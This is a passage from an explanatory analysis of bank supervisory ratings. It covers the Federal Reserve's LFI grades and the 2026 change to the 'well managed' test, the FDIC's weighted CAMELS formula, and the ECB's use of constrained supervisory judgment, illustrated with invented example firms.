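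A composite might dilute the component grades. Suppose Marlow gets a Deficient-1 for governance, the top grade for both capital and liquidity, and an overall "Conditionally Meets Expectations". Busy directors might take comfort from the overall grade and put off fixing governance. If the composite were always the worst component grade, it would be a Deficient-1, and a director who read nothing else would not know that capital and liquidity were fine.

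Either way, the directors would also have the component grades. A composite could mislead them only if they paid more attention to it than to those grades. That is plausible, especially when legal consequences depend on the composite, and it could happen even if the composite added no information. But the Federal Reserve cited no evidence that composites had misled directors. It had been giving them to holding companies since 2004 and could have checked whether companies with a satisfactory composite were slower to fix a weak component.

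A composite is one grade, so it contains less detail than three. It can give the fuller view the commenters claim only if examiners use it to reflect something the components leave out, such as the connection between Tern's problems. It would be a poor remedy for other omissions. If Marlow's property loans were going bad while its capital remained ample, a lower composite would show that something was wrong without identifying the loans. A separate grade for asset quality would better identify the problem.

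### The question returns in 2025

The Federal Reserve asked about a composite again in July 2025, when it proposed to let a company with a single Deficient-1 grade count as well managed. Covington's *Proposed Revisions to the Federal Reserve's LFI Rating System* (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve asked whether a composite should decide well-managed status and how to define one.

Adriana Kugler, then a Federal Reserve governor, wanted a composite. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Kugler (2025) agreed that a company should not lose its status over one isolated deficiency, but objected that a company with several deficiencies would still pass if they all fell within a single component.

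Suppose Marlow has a Deficient-1 for governance because of its credit card business alone, while Tern has one because its audit, compliance and data systems are all failing. Each has one failing component, so they get the same result on a test that counts components. Examiners could give Tern a Deficient-2 only if its problems already threatened its safety. A composite set by judgment could distinguish the two companies, as Kugler hoped. Separate grades for the parts of governance could too, and they would also show the directors where the faults were.

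No comment on the proposal supported a composite, and several opposed one, so the Federal Reserve did not add one. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve did not add a separate management rating either. Several commenters had asked for a composite in 2018, possibly because, under the original test, a company with one bad component could hope that an overall grade would excuse it. The 2025 proposal offered that relief directly, and a composite set by judgment might have reduced it.

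### Other choices about the scale

The Federal Reserve cut the number of grades from five to four because examiners had rarely given large companies a 1 or a 5. One commenter feared that this would make the ratings less nuanced and cause accidental downgrades. But if examiners mostly used 2, 3 and 4, the new scale could be more nuanced than the old one, provided they use all four grades. It does lose detail at the bottom, where a grade for extreme cases can be worth keeping even if examiners rarely use it. CAMELS has two grades, 4 and 5, for banks that may fail, while Deficient-2 covers both a company whose safety is threatened and one that is already unsafe.

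Two commenters wanted a "Strong" grade above "Broadly Meets Expectations". The Federal Reserve refused because such a grade might imply that it expected companies to exceed its standards, and because the grade would have no supervisory consequences. But a grade without supervisory consequences can still show a company how well it is doing. If Marlow's liquidity planning declined from excellent to barely adequate, its grade would not change, and its directors would have to learn about the decline from the examiners' reports. The first reason is better, since a company that spends money to get from adequate to "Strong" may do more to satisfy its examiners than to make itself safer.

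A few commenters also asked for subcomponent grades like those in RFI. They argued that these grades would help examiners treat companies consistently and help companies find and correct their faults. The Federal Reserve replied that the parts of each component are connected. For example, a company's liquidity depends on how well it plans for withdrawals, and good risk management depends on oversight by the directors. It said examiners would explain the details during the year.

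The argument that a composite can dilute its three components can also be made against the component grades, since each one summarizes several judgments. The Federal Reserve can answer that liquidity planning and cash are more closely connected than liquidity and governance are. That answer works for the two financial components but is less convincing for governance, where one grade covers everything from the composition of the board to consumer protection.

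### A grade that serves as a warning

The conditional grade is the most original part of the scale. Supervisors already told companies informally when a downgrade was likely, and the Federal Reserve turned that practice into a grade. Marlow can receive "Conditionally Meets Expectations" for its late liquidity reports and still count as well managed, but it has to agree a timetable for fixing the problem. It should move up if it meets the timetable and no new problems appear. If it misses the timetable, examiners will most likely give it a Deficient-1, because the failure suggests that it is unable to remain safe.

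In 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed a grade then called "Satisfactory Watch" and said that companies should generally have no more than 18 months to resolve the problems behind it. Commenters objected that many repairs, such as replacing computer systems, take longer. The final version sets no fixed time limit, though the Federal Reserve still does not intend companies to keep the grade for long. A company that has nearly fixed one problem can keep the grade when examiners find another, unless the new problem is part of a deeper pattern.

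The flexibility is sensible for any single repair, but it weakens the warning. A company could move from one unfinished repair to the next for years without a downgrade ever coming due. Examiners would have to decide when separate problems had become a pattern, and the company would have an incentive to argue that they had not.

A company with a Deficient-1 can also move up to this grade once its repairs are far enough along that its future safety is no longer at significant risk. It does not have to wait until every repair is finished and checked, and an enforcement action may still be in force.

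### Words, numbers and the missing composite

Most of these choices would be possible in a system with both numbers and a composite.

| Choice | What the reason for it concerns | Possible with numbers and a composite? |
|---|---|---|
| No composite | How to report on the whole company | No |
| Four grades | How many steps the scale needs | Yes, with grades from 1 to 4 |
| No "Strong" grade | Where the top of the scale should be | Yes, if 1 meant "meets expectations" |
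| No subcomponent grades | How much detail to grade | Yes |
| A conditional grade | Warning a company before it faces consequences | Yes, if 2 were defined as a warning |
| More descriptive names | Words | Yes, if each number had a name |

Only the last choice was about wording. The Federal Reserve replaced "Satisfactory" with "Broadly Meets Expectations", and "Satisfactory Watch" with "Conditionally Meets Expectations", so that the names would match the definitions. A director can learn from "Conditionally", but not from a 2, that the grade depends on what the company does next. This is a reason to name grades well, but the Federal Reserve made no comparable argument against attaching numbers to them.

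Dropping the numbers and the composite created a legal problem. Three provisions in the Federal Reserve's regulations gave certain freedoms only to companies with a composite of 1 or 2, which the largest companies would no longer receive. The Federal Reserve amended the provisions to cover companies that it considered "satisfactory" under whichever rating system applied, and it then had to define "satisfactory" for a company with three separate grades.

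## How separate grades still become one decision

To count as well managed under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company needs a CAMEL composite of 1 or 2, or "an equivalent rating under an equivalent rating system". It also needs at least a satisfactory rating for management, "if such a rating is given". A large holding company gets neither a composite nor a management rating, but the law still requires a decision on whether it is well managed.

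A holding company can become a "financial holding company" if it is well managed, owns only well-managed banks and meets some other conditions. It may then underwrite and deal in securities, and buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first. A company that loses its well-managed status can lose some of these freedoms, along with faster handling of some applications.

To apply the law, the Federal Reserve (2025) treats the three LFI grades together as equivalent to a composite. A rule turns them into one overall result, well managed or not, without examiners choosing an overall grade.

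### The rule of 2019 and the rule of 2026

Under the worst-component rule that the Federal Reserve used from February 2019 until 15 January 2026, a company graded Deficient-1 or Deficient-2 in any of its three components did not count as "well managed". The two higher grades, "Broadly Meets Expectations" and "Conditionally Meets Expectations", both counted as satisfactory.

On 16 January 2026, a counting rule replaced the earlier rule. If a company has two satisfactory grades, they can now make up for a Deficient-1 in the third, but not for a Deficient-2.

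| Capital | Liquidity | Governance | Well managed under the 2019 rule? | Well managed under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Yes | Yes |
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Yes | Yes |
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | No | Yes |
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-1 | No | Yes |
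| Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Deficient-1 | No | No |
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-2 | No | No |

Both rules are equivalent to adding up penalty points. A satisfactory grade can count as 0 points, a Deficient-1 as 1 and a Deficient-2 as 2. Under the 2019 rule a company passed only with a total of 0, and under the 2026 rule it passes with 0 or 1. Any penalty of 2 or more for a Deficient-2 would give the same results, so the points don't imply that it is twice as bad as a Deficient-1.

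### Passing profiles and passing companies

Under the worst-component rule, 8 of the 64 possible profiles passed, because each of the three components needed one of the two satisfactory grades (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Under the counting rule, those 8 still pass, and so does every profile with one Deficient-1 and two satisfactory grades. There are 12 of these, because the Deficient-1 can be in any of the three components and each of the other two can have either satisfactory grade (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). In total, 20 profiles now pass.

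The share of profiles that pass has risen from 12.5% to about 31%, but the share of companies that pass is different because companies are not spread evenly across the profiles. About a third of large institutions had one of the 8 passing profiles at the end of 2023, and about 60% did two years later. The effect of adding 12 more passing profiles depended on how many companies had exactly one Deficient-1.

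The table gives the approximate share of large institutions that counted as well managed. The June 2025 figure is from KPMG, the accounting firm, and the others are from American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, which drew on the Federal Reserve's reports.

| Date | Rule | Share well managed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | Worst-component | Below 50% |
| End of 2023 | Worst-component | About a third |
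| End of 2024 | Worst-component | Below 40% |
| 30 June 2025 | Worst-component | About half |
| 31 December 2025 | Worst-component | About 60% |
| 31 January 2026 | Counting | About 80% |

The rule did not change between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the rise of about 27 percentage points in those two years came from better grades, apart from any effect of companies entering or leaving the group. The next rise of about 20 points came in a single month, when few companies would have received new grades. The Federal Reserve attributes it to the revised definition.

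Press accounts did not separate these two causes. The headline of Walker (2026), *LFI revamp gives banks best ratings yet*, credited the improvement to the revision. American Banker also reported that ratings had climbed because of the new framework, and that the Federal Reserve had revised its 2025 figure upwards to reflect it. But the Federal Reserve's report describes the institutions that were well managed on 31 December as satisfactory in all three components, which is the old test. The 2025 figure was probably higher than in the previous report because grades improved in the second half of the year. The revision did not change the criteria for any component grade, so a company could gain well-managed status in January without any of its grades improving.

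It is harder to tell why the grades themselves improved. Companies may have fixed their problems, or examiners may have become more lenient. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus more on significant threats to safety and less on shortcomings in procedures and documents. That may explain some of the rise from about half to 60% in the second half of the year, but it came too late to explain the earlier rise from below 40%.

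### Seven holding companies, but three banking groups

Before it adopted the counting rule, the Federal Reserve estimated the rule's effect on the grades that 36 holding companies had in the third quarter of 2025. Under the old rule 17 of them failed, and under the new rule 10 would fail. The change in definition alone would move seven companies, or 19% of the total, from failing to passing, which is close to the 20-point rise in January.

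Only three of those seven would gain the full benefit, because the legal test also covers the rest of the banking group. A group can lose its freedom to expand if any of its banks has a CAMELS composite or management rating of 3 or worse. Foreign groups face a similar test on their US branches and combined US operations. Of the 17 groups that failed under the old rule, 14 had an unsatisfactory rating of this kind as well as a deficient LFI grade, so a new rule for LFI grades could not by itself make them pass.

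| Third quarter of 2025, 36 companies | Not well managed, 2019 rule | Not well managed, 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the holding company's LFI grades | 17 | 10 |
| Counting the ratings of its banks and US operations too | 17 | 14 |

In effect, the law still applies a worst-component rule to the group, because every grade has to pass. One of those grades is the bank's CAMELS composite, which examiners set by judgment. The largest banking groups therefore still depend on a composite, although their holding companies no longer have one.

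The January share of about 80% counts only LFI grades, so it probably overstates how many groups can expand freely. Based on late 2025 grades, 26 of the 36 holding companies (72%) would have passed under the new rule, but only 22 of the 36 groups (61%). The Federal Reserve expects the true effect to be between three and seven companies. Its estimate of three assumes that the other ratings stay the same, but LFI grades affect the rating of a foreign bank's combined US operations, and the ratings of subsidiary banks may change too.

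### The case for the counting rule

The Federal Reserve's main reason for the change was its experience since 2018 with companies that had a single Deficient-1, but the notice does not list them or report how they fared. The evidence in the notice is mostly financial. In the second quarter of 2025, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was on average about 3 percentage points higher at companies that were not well managed than at well-managed ones. Large banks had also done well in that year's stress test, which estimates their losses in a severe recession.

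Michelle Bowman had called this an "odd mismatch" in a February 2025 speech, before she became vice chair for supervision, and asked whether examiners' subjective concerns about nonfinancial matters were driving the ratings. KPMG's summary of the Federal Reserve's mid-2025 report partly supports that explanation, since the "vast majority" of unsatisfactory grades were for governance and controls.

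The capital figures show that the old rule failed many companies in no immediate financial danger. But a Deficient-1 meant that a company's future safety was at significant risk, not that it was in immediate danger. A company that fails because of governance will usually have adequate capital, or it would probably have a bad capital grade too. One commenter added that Congress requires a company to be both "well capitalized" and "well managed", and so did not assume that one implies the other. The Federal Reserve agreed that the two are separate, but said that financial strength is relevant to both.

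The Federal Reserve changed the consequences of the governance grade but not its criteria. If examiners had been too harsh on governance, changing the criteria would have been the more direct remedy. A company with a Deficient-1 now escapes the main penalty for that grade, whether or not the grade was fair.

The Federal Reserve also wanted to align the LFI system with its other rating systems, none of which, it said, determines the composite "based solely on a single component rating". Under CAMELS, a single 3 still allows a composite of 2, but a single 4 generally does not, so one bad component can be enough there too. The counting rule is similar if a Deficient-1 is like a 3 and a Deficient-2 is like a 4 or 5.

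Some commenters disputed that comparison. A bank can get a CAMELS composite of 2 only if its managers can readily correct its weaknesses, whereas a company usually gets a Deficient-1 because it cannot correct the problem in the normal course of business. The Federal Reserve answered that a Deficient-1 can reflect a discrete deficiency in a company that is otherwise sound. That is true of some companies, but a CAMELS examiner could give those a 2 and the rest a 3, while all of them pass under the counting rule.

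### Slower growth after losing the status

The Federal Reserve's economic analysis compared how fast companies grew before and after they lost well-managed status between 2020 and 2025. Their assets grew by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and 1.1% in the year after. Assets at companies that kept the status throughout grew by about 6.7% a year. Lending followed the same pattern.

These figures are consistent with the restrictions slowing growth, but they don't establish it. Before they lost the status, the downgraded companies were growing at about half the rate of the others. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the problems behind a downgrade, or the work of fixing them, could also have slowed growth. A better comparison would be between companies with similar problems that fell just above and just below the threshold for the status. The counting rule may make this possible,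 since it gave some companies the status while their grades stayed the same. But there were only three to seven of them, so any estimate would be rough.

Even if the restrictions did slow growth, that might have been desirable. Several commenters argued that badly run companies become riskier as they grow, and the notice cites a 2020 Dallas Fed paper by Frame, McLemore and Mihov on rapid growth and operational risk. The Federal Reserve pointed instead to research on economies of scale and to the value some mergers create. It expected the new rule to increase risk-taking slightly at most but gave no figure for the increase, so its conclusion that the benefits justify the costs rests largely on judgment.

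### A company whose only deficiency is in governance

Suppose Marlow Financial, the invented holding company from earlier, has ample capital and a sound plan for paying its depositors, and gets the top grade for both. Its system for detecting money laundering misses many suspicious payments, and replacing it will take three years and affect every business line. Examiners give Marlow a Deficient-1 for governance.

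Under the worst-component rule, Marlow was not well managed. It could have had to get permission before buying a small securities dealer, and the Federal Reserve presumed that it would take enforcement action against Marlow. Under the counting rule, Marlow is well managed, and if its banks are too, it may be able to buy the dealer without getting permission first. The Federal Reserve may still take enforcement action, but it no longer presumes that it will.

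The old result was too broad in one respect, because it also restricted purchases that had nothing to do with money laundering. The new result may be too narrow, because the dealer's customers would make payments that Marlow's faulty system would have to check, so this purchase could make the problem worse. The Federal Reserve says it will consider the concerns behind a Deficient-1 when a company applies to expand, where they are relevant to the legal test for approval, but that does not help with a purchase that needs no application.

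Now suppose that Marlow's governance is satisfactory but it gets a Deficient-1 for liquidity. The counting rule passes it too. Bowman objected to subjective grades for governance, but the rule treats all three components alike, so ample capital and good governance can now offset weak liquidity. The Federal Reserve could have limited the exception to governance. That rule would pass only 12 profiles, but it would probably help most of the same companies, because most of the bad grades were for governance.

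Some commenters read the law in the opposite way. They argue that the governance grade is effectively a management rating, so a company needs a satisfactory one to count as well managed. An exception covering only capital and liquidity would allow 16 profiles to pass, more than an exception for governance alone, but it would probably help very few companies.

The Federal Reserve replied that all three LFI components cover aspects of management, so a Deficient-1 for governance reflects less of a company's management than a 3 for management does under CAMELS. That describes the system fairly, but the governance grade still covers most of what people usually mean by management. Until 2026 the Federal Reserve's argument had little practical effect, because a company with a Deficient-1 for governance lost its status anyway; now the exception for governance depends on that argument.

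The counting rule also makes it more important which component examiners assign a fault to. Suppose one unreliable data system delays Marlow's liquidity reports and also hides breaches of its risk limits. Marlow passes if examiners treat this as a governance problem and give one Deficient-1, but fails if they also mark down liquidity and give a second. Under the worst-component rule, the second Deficient-1 would not have changed the result. A company with one Deficient-1 now has a strong reason to argue that any new problem belongs in the same component.

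### Whether companies will still fix the problem

The Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve, adopted the counting rule on 5 November 2025. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against it. Sullivan & Cromwell reports the vote as six to one, and American Banker as five to one.

Barr had opposed the change since it was proposed. According to Reg Report's *Controversial rating framework easing ‘well-managed’ score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025), he said it "would introduce greater risk to the banking system" and remove the presumption that companies will act to fix significant deficiencies. Bowman defended the final rule, arguing that ratings should reflect a company's overall condition rather than "isolated deficiencies in a single component".

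Several of the ten comments on the proposal raised Barr's concern about incentives, and some pointed out that the holding company of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Federal Reserve replied that the failure raised issues broader than well-managed status. It accepted that companies might be "marginally less incentivized" to fix a single Deficient-1, but noted that they would still lose the status if the grade fell to Deficient-2. Supervisors could also still require companies to fix problems and take enforcement action against them.

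The threat of a Deficient-2 is a weak incentive for a company like Marlow. It would get that grade only if its deficiencies threatened its safety now, and a faulty system for detecting money laundering could run for years without coming close to that. The risk of a second Deficient-1 is probably a stronger incentive, because Marlow already has the one it is allowed and would lose its status if it had any serious problem with capital or liquidity. But Marlow can respond to that risk by taking more care over capital and liquidity while leaving the old system in place, whereas under the worst-component rule it had to fix the system to get its status back.

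Much therefore depends on how supervisors use enforcement. The Federal Reserve disclosed that, even under the old presumption, it had sometimes taken no enforcement action over a Deficient-1 because of the circumstances. The presumption is now gone even for a company with several Deficient-1 grades, although that company still loses its well-managed status. A company with only one no longer loses that status, so most of the pressure to fix the problem must now come from a deadline set by its examiners and backed by a credible threat of enforcement.

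## Combining grades by formula or by judgment

The Federal Reserve's tests for well-managed status treat every satisfactory grade alike, so a company with two excellent grades does no better than one with two barely acceptable ones. An average reflects these differences, which may seem fairer to a firm with one weak area and several strong ones. But to average grades, somebody has to decide how much worse each grade is than the one above it, and most rating scales don't specify that.

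### Why an average depends on the spacing of grades

CAMELS and the LFI system both use ordinal scales, which only put grades in order. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), gave the hardness of minerals as an example. A mineral that scratches another is harder, but the scratch doesn't show how much harder. Replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others in the same order loses no information.

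Suppose a supervisor grades two firms on three components, with 1 as the best grade. Firm A gets 1, 1 and 4, and firm B gets 2, 2 and 3.

| Firm | Grades | Average if a 4 counts as 4 | Average if a 4 counts as 8 | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 4 |
| B | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3 |

A has the better average on the usual spacing, and B has the better one if a 4 counts as 8, although neither firm's grades have changed. A much smaller change would be enough. A is one grade better than B in two components and one grade worse in the third. If v(1), v(2) and so on are the values given to the grades, A has the better average only when:

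v(4) − v(3) < 2 × (v(2) − v(1))

For A to rank ahead of B, the step from 3 to 4 has to be less than twice as serious as the step from 1 to 2. If the other grades keep their usual values, the firms tie when a 4 counts as 5, and B ranks ahead when a 4 counts as more than 5.

For banks, the step from 3 to 4 is probably more serious than the step from 1 to 2. Under the 1996 CAMELS definitions, banks with a composite of 1 or 2 are sound, while failure is unlikely at 3 and a distinct possibility at 4. A supervisor could base the value a formula assigns to each grade on how often banks with that grade have failed, but it would need enough failures to estimate those rates.

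Changing the spacing between grades can change the order of two firms' averages only when each firm is better in at least one component, which is also when a supervisor most needs help comparing them. A firm with grades of 1, 2 and 3, for example, has a better average than firm B on any spacing, because it is better in one component and equal in the others. Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal grades often gives useful results, even though the scale doesn't strictly justify it.

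The worst-component rule avoids the spacing problem because a 4 is worse than a 3 whatever values they are assigned. Firm B therefore always ranks ahead of firm A. But the rule requires a 4 to mean the same thing in every component. If A's 4 is for handling customer complaints and B's 3 is for liquidity, B may well be in more danger. The LFI system's nearly identical definitions for each component are meant to prevent this. An average also requires comparable grades, unless its weights happen to correct for the difference.

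### What an average lets a firm trade

An average also lets a strong component make up for a weak one. With equal weights, a firm whose liquidity grade slips from 3 to 4 can restore its average by improving its governance grade from 2 to 1.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote for people who build country rankings, warns that the weights in an average are easy to misread as measures of each component's importance. They actually set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures, where higher is better. Both average 6. A geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product of the four scores) gives 2.14 and 6, so it penalizes the uneven country.

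A geometric mean of supervisory grades also depends on spacing, so it doesn't solve the problem. It works as intended only if high numbers are good, so the supervisor must first reverse the scale. On a reversed four-grade scale, firm A has 4, 4 and 1, which multiply to 16, and firm B has 3, 3 and 2, which multiply to 18, so B is ahead. On a reversed five-grade scale, the same grades become 5, 5 and 2 for A, which multiply to 50, and 4, 4 and 3 for B, which multiply to 48. A is now ahead only because the scale has a fifth grade that neither firm received.

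In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion used the term "mashup" for an index whose maker chooses the components and weights with little guidance from theory or practice. He wanted the makers of such indices to state the trade-offs their indices imply. In a later paper, *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, he worked out those trade-offs for the United Nations index, which had switched to a geometric mean in 2010. Under the new formula, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe counted for as much as about half a dollar of annual income per person, a trade-off few people would defend if asked directly.

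Bank ratings have a better basis than most country indices, because there are good reasons to think a bank needs capital, liquidity and competent managers. But those reasons don't show how much extra capital makes up for poor management.

### How the FDIC prices deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has to answer that question for smaller banks, because it uses a weighted average of their CAMELS component grades to help set their insurance premiums. Capital and management each have a weight of 25%, asset quality has 20%, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk have 10% each:

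weighted average = 0.25C + 0.20A + 0.25M + 0.10E + 0.10L + 0.10S

These weights appear in part 327 of the FDIC's regulations, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 4 August 2026. An earlier FDIC pricing document used the same weights for banks in its lowest risk category. The formula now covers small banks that have had federal insurance for at least five years.

The FDIC calculates a bank's initial rate by multiplying each of eight inputs by a fixed number and adding up the results. One input is the bank's supervisory ratings. The other seven, as listed in LegalFix's 2019 copy of the rule, are financial ratios covering capital, profits, bad loans, repossessed property, brokered deposits, growth over the past year and the mix of loans.

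The table applies the weights to three profiles. The first is Alder Creek, the invented bank from earlier, in the year when management was its only weak component.

| Bank | Profile | Plain average | FDIC weighted average | Composite under CAMELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Creek | 2-2-3-2-2-2 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2 or 3 |
| Alder Creek, if its only 3 were for earnings | 2-2-2-3-2-2 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2 or 3 |
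| A bank weak only in liquidity | 1-1-1-1-4-1 | 1.50 | 1.30 | Generally no better than 3 |

Anyone can work out the trade-offs from the published weights, as Ravallion wanted. One grade of management offsets one grade of capital, or two and a half grades of earnings. A banker who thinks management counts for too much can dispute a stated 25% more easily than a weight an examiner applied without stating it.

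The third bank shows the danger of letting strong grades offset a weak one. Its liquidity grade is a 4, but its weighted average is far better than Alder Creek's. The FDIC guards against such results by also using the composite. Its *Assessments* (2016), a proposal to revise how small banks' premiums are set, uses the composite to set a minimum and maximum for the rate that the formula produces. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2023, initial rates per $100 of the amount on which premiums are charged ranged from 5 to 18 cents a year for banks with a composite of 1 or 2, 8 to 32 cents for a 3, and 18 to 32 cents for a 4 or 5.

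The examiner's judgment therefore limits the formula, but only loosely. The bank with poor liquidity would have to pay at least 8 cents if its composite were 3, but Alder Creek could still pay more with a composite of 2. This looseness matters less for a premium than it would for a decision to allow a merger. An insurer can tolerate small pricing errors at individual banks if its prices are about right across thousands of them, and a bank that pays a cent too much can carry on with its business.

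### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s. Paul Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), reviewed about 20 studies of forecasts such as whether a student would do well in training or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), analysed 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and that experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%.

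One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same information, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently on different days. The exact weights often matter less than people expect. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that formulas with equal weights, or even random weights with the correct sign, could predict better than experts. This makes the FDIC's exact percentages less of a concern for banks whose components are all about equally good, but the weights matter more for banks with uneven profiles.

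These results don't mean that a formula could replace examiners. In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer found that human judgment was more useful for collecting information than for combining it. The FDIC's method similarly relies on examiners to decide whether a bank's managers deserve a 2 or a 3, which no ratio can settle, and then uses a formula to add up the grades.

The research is less decisive for bank ratings than the averages suggest. Most of the studies covered outcomes that happened often enough to check the forecasts against. Bank failures are rare, and supervisors respond to a bad rating by trying to prevent failure. If they succeed, an accurate rating will look like a mistake. Supervisors also need the composite to decide where to send examiners, so its value depends on more than how well it predicts failure.

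Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on 90% of Friday evenings. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But experts find such exceptions too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's answer and could override it, and the experts generally did worse than if they had always accepted it. This suggests that a supervisor who wants both a formula and room for exceptions should limit the exceptions, or at least make examiners justify them.

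### The European Central Bank's constrained judgment

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises more than 110 large banking groups in the euro area, has tried to do both. Its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) scores each bank on four elements: its business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital, and its risks to liquidity and funding. Scores run from 1 for low risk to 4 for high risk, and supervisors can add a plus or minus to a 2 or 3. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) describes three phases:

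1. Supervisors collect data and decide which of the bank's risks are material.
2. Standard indicators, such as measures of profitability, give an automatic starting score for the level of risk. For governance, supervisors instead check whether the bank complies with selected requirements.
3. Supervisors study the bank in more depth and may adjust the score within a set range, recording their reasons.

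Under the ECB's "constrained judgement", supervisors can raise or lower a score, but they all start from the same indicators, which makes banks easier to compare.

Supervisors also use both rules and judgment to combine the level of a risk with how well the bank controls it. Adequate controls, scored 2, leave the score for the level of risk unchanged. Supervisors may improve the combined score if controls are strong, and may worsen it if controls are weak or inadequate. A bank with risky loans can therefore offset some of the risk by managing them well. For risks to capital, supervisors then take a weighted average of the scores for credit, market, operational and interest rate risk.

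The overall score starts as the plain average of the four elements. In *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, a study published by the ECB, Bobeică and Oprică point out two weaknesses in this average. It treats the elements as perfect substitutes, so strength in one can offset weakness in another, and it does not capture how risks can make each other worse. Supervisors can correct for both when they adjust the score. They may also consider how similar banks are doing, the state of the economy, the bank's plans for capital and liquidity, and how much risk the ECB will tolerate.

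The permitted range of adjustment is wide. Bobeică and Oprică cite a 2015 ECB text that lets supervisors improve a score by one notch or worsen it by two on a four-grade scale. The extra room to worsen a score makes sense if missing a weak bank does more harm than troubling a sound one. But if a bank scores 1 for its business model, 2 for governance, 1 for capital and 4 for liquidity, its average is 2, and supervisors could choose any overall score from 1 to 4. The range then doesn't constrain them at all, and any discipline has to come from the written reasons and from comparison with other banks.

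### How supervisors use the freedom

Bobeică and Oprică could measure judgment directly in scores from 2016 to 2024, because the ECB has both the automatic score and the final one. Changes in judgment accounted for 41% of the movement when overall scores improved and 47% when they worsened. Part of this may be rounding, since an average can fall between two grades and they count any gap between the two scores as judgment. But the figures exclude the judgment supervisors had already used in scoring each element.

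The study also estimated how adjustments varied with a bank's other scores. Adding these estimates to each element's 0.25 weight in the average shows roughly how much each score affected yearly changes in the final score.

| Score | Weight in the automatic average | Estimated adjustment | Approximate weight in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Governance | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
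| Capital | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Liquidity | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| Credit risk | None of its own; it feeds into capital | +0.11 | 0.11 |

Supervisors gave all four elements less weight than the formula did. If each element worsened by one grade, the overall score would worsen by only about half a grade, leaving aside any separate change in credit risk. Supervisors were smoothing the score, which avoids alarm over a temporary dip but could also delay a warning.

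Credit risk affected overall scores beyond its contribution to the capital score. From 2021 to 2024, this effect was clear when overall scores worsened but not when they improved. Bobeică and Oprică suggest that supervisors did not want improvements elsewhere to hide a deterioration in lending. If so, supervisors were using judgment to limit how far strong grades could offset weak ones.

Liquidity had the lowest weight in practice. The study plausibly attributes this to the ample liquidity that central banks provided in those years, but a bank short of cash can fail faster than one with bad loans. Supervisors who learn in calm years to give liquidity little weight would have to change their habits quickly in a panic, whereas a formula would have kept liquidity's weight at 0.25 throughout.

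Factors common to all banks explained only about 20% to 30% of the changes in judgment. The rest was specific to particular banks, which could reflect real knowledge of each bank or could mean that different teams would have scored the same bank differently. The data cannot separate these two explanations, and Bobeică and Oprică recommend independent internal checks to reduce unwarranted variation. They also cite a 2024 study by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, which found that examiners' discretion was a sizable part of US ratings too.

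### Recent changes to the European review

The ECB now lets supervisors spread much of the detailed work over several years. They still do a core assessment of all four elements every year, but they choose which areas to examine in depth. An overall score may therefore combine a thorough recent review of one area with an older review of another, and an average gives both the same weight.

The ECB has also changed how it sets the extra capital that each bank must hold. Until 2020 it based this requirement on the overall score, though the link was not fixed. From 2021 it looked more closely at particular risks, and the method that applies from the 2026 review ties the requirement more directly to those risks. The overall score still summarizes the bank's condition, but a supervisor who wants more capital to cover a particular risk has less need to adjust the overall score to get it.

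Other changes point towards more judgment. On 26 June 2026, the ECB announced the results of a review of its publications. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) describes the outcome as fewer publications and "a more judgement-led model" of supervision. The European Banking Authority, which writes guidelines for supervisors across the European Union, has drafted new guidelines for the supervisory review of banks. Under the draft, according to banking.vision, supervisors should not treat the considerations listed for each score as a mechanical checklist.

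The ECB still averages banks' overall scores when it reports on them as a group. It reported that the average improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025. That is a reasonable summary of the trend, but the size of the improvement, like any average of grades, depends on the assumption that the grades are evenly spaced.

### What an examiner can notice

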